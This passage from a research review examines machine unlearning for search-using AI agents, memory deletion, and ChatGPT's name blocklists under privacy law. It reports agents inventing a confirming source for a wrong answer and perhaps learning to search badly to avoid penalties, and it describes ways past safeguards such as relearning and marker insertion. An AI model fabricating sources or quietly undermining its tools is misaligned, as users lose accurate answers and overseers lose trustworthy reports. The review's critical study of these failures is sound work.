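| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | 29.8 → 15.8 | 56.7 → 55.1 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.9 → 22.4 | 44.1 → 40.5 |

The score on forgotten facts fell in every test but stayed 3 to 12 points above the first-stage model's score without tools. On Qwen-3-4B, turning on the tools added 22.8 points on RWKU before the second stage and 2.4 points after it.

The results again differ widely between question types, which the averages don't show. The Qwen-3-4B agent's score fell from 48.2 to 12.5 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, but only from 78.3 to 58.3 on plain questions. That is still about twice the first-stage model's score on plain questions without tools, and ordinary users are most likely to ask plain questions.

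Two simpler second stages lowered the overall score less than the full method did. Fine-tuning the model on fixed refusals brought it down to 59.9. Trajectory DPO, in which the judge picks the best and worst of four attempts and the model learns to prefer the best, brought it down to 58.1. Neither helped much on plain questions, where they scored 76.7 and 83.3. Both did less damage to neighbouring knowledge (58.8 and 60.5, against 55.8 for the full method) and took a little over an hour to train instead of two.

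The full method's advantage depends on the judge. Two people scored 72 trajectories and agreed exactly on 71. The judge's score had the same sign as theirs 83 per cent of the time and matched exactly 64 per cent of the time. When the sign is wrong, the judge may reward a trajectory it should penalise. Chen and colleagues also trained with two other judges, which agreed with people less often. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the forget score was 60.0, no better than fine-tuning on refusals.

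Most of these results probably come from questions that the model also saw in training. Chen and colleagues tested new questions separately, but only for one person, Stephen King. They trained on 28 questions about him and tested on the other 19, and the score fell from 52.6 to 36.8. Those scores match 10 and 7 correct answers, so the improvement is three questions. Chen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is too little to tell whether the model would withhold a fact about King that its second-stage training did not cover.

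Chen and colleagues also have no control that starts the second stage from the original model instead of an unlearned one. The judge penalises a revealed fact whether it came from the weights or from a search, so the second stage might work nearly as well alone. Without that control, we don't know how much the first stage contributes to the final result.

### Searching less or using less

After the second stage, the Qwen-3-4B agent still called a tool on 63.6 per cent of the forget questions, down from 76.6 per cent. This drop in searching alone would lower the score by about 6 points. The score fell by 21, so most of the decline must have other causes.

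The comparison is clearer when the prompt tells the agent to retrieve information before answering. In that setting, the first-stage agent scored 89.9 and the second-stage agent scored 59.6. If each agent's score with its tools disabled measures its recall, $f \cdot u$ fell from about 0.81 to 0.26.

The estimate doesn't separate $f$ from $u$, so it can't show whether the model ignores or withholds good results or has learned to search badly. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the second-stage agent searched a film database. This could be a simple mistake, or the agent could have learned to choose a poor tool because it lost reward whenever the answer appeared in a result. The recorded trajectories could show how often a search returned the answer before and after the second stage.

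What the agent learned isn't limited to particular tools. With the search tools swapped and no retraining, its forget score was 46.7, almost the same as with the original tools. The agent did worse at withholding when the prompt told it to copy a tool's output exactly, which raised its score from 47.5 to 57.7.

Lin and colleagues distinguish between blocking a tool call and removing the agent's tendency to seek the information. By their standard, the second stage has only partly succeeded, since the agent still calls a tool on most forget questions. A developer with the weights might also be able to reverse the second stage's training by retraining the model. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but Deeb and Roger had earlier found that a little training undid several kinds of unlearning.

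### The cost to honesty

The search of the film database didn't return the collection's author, though one of the results was a film with "H. P. Lovecraft's" in its title. The agent then named Ramsey Campbell, a different horror writer. It said the search had not directly given this information, but that "external knowledge confirms Ramsey Campbell as the author". The trajectory contains no such confirmation, so the user gets a false reason to trust a wrong answer.

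Chen and colleagues show two other replies from second-stage agents. One agent, asked where King was born, searched, found material about thriller films and asked which King the user meant, which is reasonable when the question gives only a surname. Another, asked to complete "King of ___", wrote "abilia", which isn't a word. None of the three agents said that it could not or would not answer.

Neither three chosen examples nor the scores can show how often each kind of reply occurs. ROUGE-L gives zero to honest refusals, nonsense words and confident falsehoods. Much of the improvement from 68.6 to 47.5 could therefore come from either refusals or false answers.

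The judge's scale does little to discourage falsehoods. It penalises fabrication on questions about facts the model should keep, but for forgotten facts it measures only whether the model looked for the answer or revealed it. A reply naming the wrong author could therefore be rated safe, or at least ambiguous. The scale could instead give clear refusals the highest score and penalise invented answers. This would probably have a drawback, because a refusal shows the user that there is something to withhold, as Shumailov and colleagues point out. For an author's name or a birthplace, that seems a much smaller harm than a false answer with an invented source.

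### Removing a fact from weights and memory together

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, called backflow, between an agent's weights and its stored memory. An agent whose weights no longer contain a fact may retrieve it from memory, and an agent whose memory no longer contains the fact may recall it from its weights, mention it in conversation and write it back into memory. The paper's method, synchronised backflow unlearning, removes information from both places, starting with the memory.

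The memory is a graph in which arrows lead from each record of a conversation to the summaries, reflections and other items that the agent derived from it. When someone asks for a deletion, the system first puts the record on a blocklist, so that searches skip it immediately. It then follows the arrows, deletes the items that depend only on blocked records, and then deletes the records themselves. The system keeps derived items that also have other sources, and marks affected reflections as outdated.

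Deleted information can survive in items derived from more than one record. Suppose a clinic's assistant stores one record that a patient takes lithium and another that she has a tremor, then writes a summary that mentions both. If she asks it to delete the lithium record, it may keep the summary, which still mentions lithium, because the tremor record is still valid. Wang and colleagues' formal definition would delete every item derived from the deleted record, but their procedure keeps items that also have another source. Rewriting the summary from the remaining records would remove the mention of lithium without losing the information about her tremor.

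For the weights, they use the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}_R\left[\text{CE}(y, f_\theta(x))\right] + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathbb{E}_F\left[\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The first term is ordinary training on the retain set. In the second term, $p_0$ is the distribution from a model with random weights, and the temperature $T$ flattens both distributions. Training therefore makes the model uncertain about forgotten questions, whereas gradient ascent and NPO can leave it confident in a wrong answer. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight given to forgetting.

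Wang and colleagues tested this on II-Medical-8B, a medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. They made it forget 100 or 1,000 questions from public medical datasets, which contain no real patients' records. The results for 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical board exams, are below. The last column shows how well an attacker can tell from the model's loss whether a question was in the training data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

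| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Detecting training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory cleaned only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights changed only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The agent still answers 73 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly, so it has not stopped giving the answers. Yet a model that had never seen those questions would probably score about 91 per cent on them, as the original model did on other unseen questions from the same exams. The method therefore lowered accuracy too far if the aim was to match a model retrained without the questions, and not nearly far enough if the aim was to withhold the answers. This is partly because a model can work out many exam answers from general medical knowledge. A fact it could not work out, such as a patient's address,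 would be a better test.

The results also give little evidence that backflow, in which memory restores what the weights have lost, is a large problem here. An agent with changed weights and an untouched memory did only 1.3 points better than the agent with both cleaned, which is about the variation between runs. Cleaning the memory did more to hide which questions had been in the training data.

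The memory deletion worked well when measured alone. Accuracy from memory on the forgotten MedQA questions fell from 78 to 14 per cent, while accuracy on the kept ones rose from 54 to 56. In a small test of the full loop, the agent retrieved the targeted entries every time before the deletion request and never afterwards. But Wang and colleagues didn't give their agent an outside search tool, which could have supplied the same facts again.

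### Memories that people ask an agent to delete

In everyday use, a person is more likely to type "please forget my address" than to give the system a list of records to delete. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested how six memory systems handle such requests, using three language models. They wrote 50 long conversations between an agent and an invented user, containing 135 requests to forget something. No system passed more than 1.5 per cent of the requests, or about two, from end to end. The systems either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

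Each conversation also has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. Without this control, a system that never stored the address would seem to have deleted it perfectly.

Requests for deletion mostly fail because memory systems copy information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a user may delete a note while a summary or search index made from it survives. Many systems only lower the priority of old records, so the right query can still retrieve them. *MemCut* (2026) uses 456 secrets written by people and finds that clues in the surrounding conversation can make a secret recoverable even after the system deletes the message that disclosed it.

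Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that models also told users they had forgotten information that they had not deleted. Her system, DellM, records which messages depend on which, much like Wang and colleagues' graph. When it deletes a message, it also deletes those that depend on it. Keeping such a record from the start seems necessary, because it is hard to reconstruct later which summary came from which message.

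### Filtering what the tools return

A provider that runs its own search tool can remove a fact before the model reads it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which an operator edits the collection of documents that the model searches. This works even with a commercial model whose weights the operator can't change, but it leaves the knowledge in those weights. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025) calls control over retrieval "simulated forgetting".

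Another approach, which *SoK* (2025) reviews, puts the material to be forgotten in a separate store. The system checks each prompt against this store, and if it finds a match, it gives the model the material with an instruction to keep it confidential. Most prompts don't match, so the model answers them as usual, and the operator can handle new requests to forget without retraining the model. However, the system has to keep the information that somebody asked it to forget. It also shows that information to the model and relies on the model to follow the instruction.

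The chain from question to answer shows why a filter and unlearning work better together. The table uses the invented values from earlier and assumes that a filter catches 95 per cent of the pages that contain the answer, which cuts $f$ from 0.9 to 0.045.

| Measures taken | r | s | f | u | P(answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Filter only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
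| Unlearning only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

With either measure alone, the model can still get the fact from the other source. Together they lower the chance of a correct answer from 0.76 to 0.13, and the model can still read normally about everything else. Real filters may catch fewer pages, since a page can state the fact in other words or another language, or give other facts that together imply it.

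A filter works only where its operator controls the tools. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, make this part of the definition of a removal request. They write

$$B_r^{\text{ctrl}} \subseteq B_r$$

where $B_r$ is everything that request $r$ covers and $B_r^{\text{ctrl}}$ is the part that the operator can change and inspect. A company with its own chatbot may control the weights, the memory and the search tool, though not the web pages. A provider that releases weights controls only those weights. If another company says it has deleted its copy, Xu and colleagues don't count that as verified removal.

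Chen and colleagues accept that training the model isn't enough and suggest combining it with access control, filtered search results and programs that watch for suspicious tool calls. They haven't tested the combination, which would mainly suit a provider that runs its own agent.

### Recognising what to withhold

A system has to recognise a fact to withhold it. The store that *SoK* describes does this by keeping a copy of the fact. The second-stage model may have learned to recognise certain questions, certain people or the facts themselves, and the existing tests don't show which. Neighbouring knowledge dropped on two of the three RWKU models, which suggests that the second-stage model sometimes withholds related facts too.

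Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows what it is refusing. Their method, token inoculation, teaches the model hazardous biology. They first continue its pretraining on biology papers, with a special marker before each sentence that seems hazardous. A program chooses which sentences to mark by measuring whether their wording is closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. At the setting they chose, it marked 40.5 per cent of the sentences.

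They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker just before each correct answer. They also train it to refuse 500 of the same questions when the marker is absent. The provider never inserts the marker when the model is in use, so the model should refuse by default. The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B responded when it had to write its own answers to hazardous questions, and how often it refused harmless questions about virology. Ordinary refusal training uses the same refusals but no marked answers.

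| Method | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Reply contained usable hazardous detail | Refused harmless virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 16.9% | 0.0% |

The models unlearned with RMU and NPO almost never refused. They gave wrong answers, some of which still contained usable procedures or quantities, according to at least one of three judge models. On the 142 questions with the most hazardous correct answers, this happened in 39 per cent of replies from both models, compared with 8.5 per cent after token inoculation. A false answer can therefore be dangerous as well as dishonest, and a test that only checks for the correct answer will miss the danger.

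Token inoculation is more selective than ordinary refusal training, but it still refused almost a third of the harmless virology questions. Lee and colleagues measure selectivity as

$$1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

From the table, this gives 0.66 for token inoculation and 0.49 for ordinary refusal training.

To test whether knowledge causes the difference, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers among the marked training questions from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that knew more hazardous material when given the marker also refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 training runs. This supports their argument but doesn't settle it, because wrong training answers also give a model conflicting information, which could itself make its refusals less consistent. Rathi and Radford found that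 a model could learn to refuse medical questions without having seen medical vocabulary. Lee and colleagues ask for a finer distinction, between hazardous and harmless questions in the same field, which plausibly takes more knowledge.

However, the method leaves all the knowledge in the model. When the researchers inserted the marker at the start of the model's reply, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology returned to 80.4 per cent, slightly above the original model's 79.2 per cent. A user can't recover the knowledge by typing the marker into a question, which makes the model refuse slightly more often. But anyone with the weights can insert the marker at the start of the reply. Lee and colleagues therefore limit the method to models that a provider runs on its own servers, where the provider could also filter the search tool.

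They tested only questions without documents or tools. A model that refuses to explain a procedure from memory might still explain it when a search result describes it, and the marked training doesn't cover that case. The training could add examples with search results and teach the model to refuse those questions too, which would make the method similar to the second stage that Chen and colleagues use.

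The approach has a more basic problem with personal facts. If someone asks a company to erase her address, and the company trains the model on the address so that it can recognise and withhold it, the company has done the opposite of what she asked.

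## Blocked names and erasure requests in deployed chatbots

OpenAI has told regulators that it can't make a trained model forget a person on request. When it accepts a request to delete someone's details from ChatGPT, it adds the details to a blocklist and filters the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The public noticed such a filter in late 2024, when ChatGPT stopped working at the mention of certain names.

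### Names that ended the conversation

When users asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it began to answer, then deleted its text and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. The chat then closed, and users had to open a new one, according to *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024). In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a reporter got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

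OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it removed the block. Several other names, including Zittrain and Turley, stayed blocked, and OpenAI did not explain why, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Press coverage quoted by Mind Matters noted that Zittrain had spoken about the right to be forgotten and that another blocked person, Guido Scorza, sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. The two may have asked for the blocks, but that was a guess.

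The answer started to appear before it vanished, so the cause was probably separate software that checked the model's output, rather than a change to the weights. The block also depended on the exact name. Many users suspected that it protected David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied having asked for it, but ZME Science reported that ChatGPT discussed him freely as "David de Rothschild". The block apparently wasn't meant for him, so this isn't evidence that a protected person's details leaked.

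An output filter does have an advantage over unlearning, which is that it acts after both recall and search. If it catches a share $b$ of the replies that contain the answer, then

$$P(\text{user sees answer}) = (1 - b)\,P(\text{answer})$$

With the invented values used earlier, an agent without unlearning answers correctly 76 per cent of the time. A filter that catches 95 per cent of those answers would lower this to about 4 per cent, whereas filtering only the search results lowered it to 61 per cent. But the share of answers the filter catches, $b$, will be much smaller if users can get the same information from a reply that omits the name.

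Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. An article archived by the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* speculates that someone could put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

### What OpenAI does with a deletion request

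Four Canadian privacy regulators gave a more detailed account in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, May 2026). They interviewed OpenAI's employees and tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI told them that reversing a model's training is not currently feasible, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones and nobody records which data changed which weights.

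That is a good argument against exact removal, but it is less convincing against methods such as NPO, which need only examples of what to forget, not a record of the original training. OpenAI also told the regulators that it may fine-tune a model to correct a false statement about someone, so it doesn't rule out changing the weights. A blocklist has the practical advantage of leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

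OpenAI acts on a deletion request only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person who asked. The regulators noted that this will often be impossible, for example when someone has a common name. OpenAI may also refuse requests from public figures, whom it generally identifies by a significant presence on the internet, such as a Wikipedia page. OpenAI might therefore refuse requests from the famous people in RWKU, so a private person's address would be a more realistic test of erasure.

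The company has since added other measures and promised to test one more. The last column of the table gives this report's own assessment of the gaps each measure leaves.

| Measure | What it changes | How the information could still reach a user |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a verified name or other detail | Input and output filters | A reply that avoids the blocked words, or an ordinary search engine |
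| Blocking one detail about a public figure | What ChatGPT may output about that person | The source page, or a reply that implies the detail |
| Masking personal details in training data | Weights of future models | A search at the time of the question |
| Prompting the model to search when asked about someone who requested a correction | The text the model reads before it answers | The old false answer, if the search fails |
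| Refusing to name public figures' minor relatives | The model's replies | The source page |

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI agreed to test refusing requests for the names and birth dates of public figures' minor relatives, even when that information is on a current web page. It has six months from the report to do so.

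The regulators also saw signs that search can expose more personal information. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions, and GPT-4 disclosed more when it used its browsing feature, which GPT-3.5 lacked. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT, so users can no longer repeat the test there.

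Canada's federal regulator accepted that people now have an adequate way to request deletion, given the technical difficulties. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta did not go as far, because OpenAI trained its models on scraped data without consent. Canadian law has no explicit right to deletion but European law does, so the federal regulator's acceptance doesn't settle whether a blocklist satisfies European law.

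### When search hides a false answer

In Europe, the best-known complaints concern false statements. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed the first in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, or block it without blocking everything about him. Two years later, OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could now block a single detail about a public figure.

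Lukasz Olejnik asked OpenAI what data it held about him and how it had obtained and processed that data. He writes that the company at one point tried to comply by blocking ChatGPT from generating data about him, which did not answer his question.

The second complaint, noyb's *Complaint* (2025), concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The reply did give his home town and the number of his sons correctly.

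OpenAI later released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web when someone asks about a person. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) reports that ChatGPT then stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but warns that the false data may remain in the model. The complaint makes the weaker claim that ChatGPT may now be less likely to repeat the story. In a reply quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also pointed to the addition of search.

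Here search hides a false statement, whereas in the experiments on unlearning it restored a true one. Let $w$ be the probability that the model tells the false story when it has no useful search result. If a useful result always prevents the story, then

$$P(\text{false story}) = w\,(1 - s f u)$$

where $s$, $f$ and $u$ again stand for searching, finding a useful text and using it correctly. With the earlier values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, about a third of the original risk remains. It would be larger for someone like Holmen if the web contains little about him, because the search may then find nothing useful.

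In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 Thinking, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites, the rate of factual errors in biographies was 3.7 per cent without browsing and 1.0 per cent with it. This is better evidence of how much search helps than the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the model was the same in both settings. But the biographies were of notable people, and the result doesn't show whether a particular falsehood would come back.

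In Holmen's case, both the underlying model and the search feature changed, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which change stopped the story. Someone could start by asking the new version the same question many times with search off. If the story appeared in 2 per cent of replies, about 150 tries would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even if it never appeared, the model might still contain it in some form, as the relearning experiments show.

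noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. It argues that only retraining the whole model could make Holmen sure that the story is gone. This would make sense for a fact that the model learned from a document. The murder story was probably never in any document, and a model retrained without any data about Holmen might still invent a crime when asked who he is. For a fabrication, training the model to admit that it doesn't know someone may do more good than removing data.

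Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken on both cases. The first was still pending a year and seven months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the commission now also handles the Holmen complaint, which noyb filed in Norway.

### Whether the model itself holds personal data

European authorities have taken different positions on whether a model's weights contain personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers. If the weights do contain it, filtering the model's output may not be enough to comply with the regulation; otherwise, a filter may be all that a person can ask for.

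Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models don't store personal data, because training turns text into fragments and statistical relationships between them. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people can't demand that a company correct or erase anything in the model itself. They can still make such demands about the inputs and outputs of a chatbot or other system built around the model. The authority also said that training must comply with the GDPR whenever it uses personal data.

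The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). It did not adopt Hamburg's general rule. One factor, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, is how likely it is that someone could extract the data from the model. The opinion also distinguishes developing a model from deploying it, so a company may have to answer separately for what it trained on and for what its product does.

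The board's approach fits the experiments better. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its models contain no copies of what they learned, an argument similar to Hamburg's. But Hu and colleagues recovered text word for word from a model that had been made to forget it, using training data that did not contain the text. It makes little difference to the person concerned whether the weights hold a copy of her address or something the model can reconstruct it from.

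An extraction test would have to examine the model alone, with the search tool and filters turned off. Someone with that access could then apply the rewording, repeated sampling and relearning tests described earlier. noyb takes a stricter position than Hamburg, arguing that the GDPR covers false data inside a system even if no user ever sees it.

### Delisting from search engines

The EU's Court of Justice had already distinguished removing a search result from deleting the page in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment. A Spanish man objected that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction connected with his debts. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. The right has limits, such as the public's interest in information about someone with a role in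 public life.

Delisting leaves the source page unchanged and may not affect the results for other searches. A search for the auction might still lead to the notice, and so might a link from another site. In a separate 2019 judgment, the court held that EU law doesn't require Google to delist a result in every country, so users in some countries may still find the page by searching for the name.

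Delisting stops a search for a person's name from leading to a page, but someone who reaches the page another way can still read the name. ChatGPT's name block is an output filter that stops it from displaying the name, but may let it describe what the page contains. Neither changes what a model learned from the page before the request.

Delisting may protect a person less from an agent than from someone who types the person's name into a search box. An agent can write several queries, follow links and combine what it finds. If it searches for the 1998 auction and opens the notice, it can read the man's name there and connect him to the auction. Its search tool may also use another company's index, or send the request from a country where the link is still listed.
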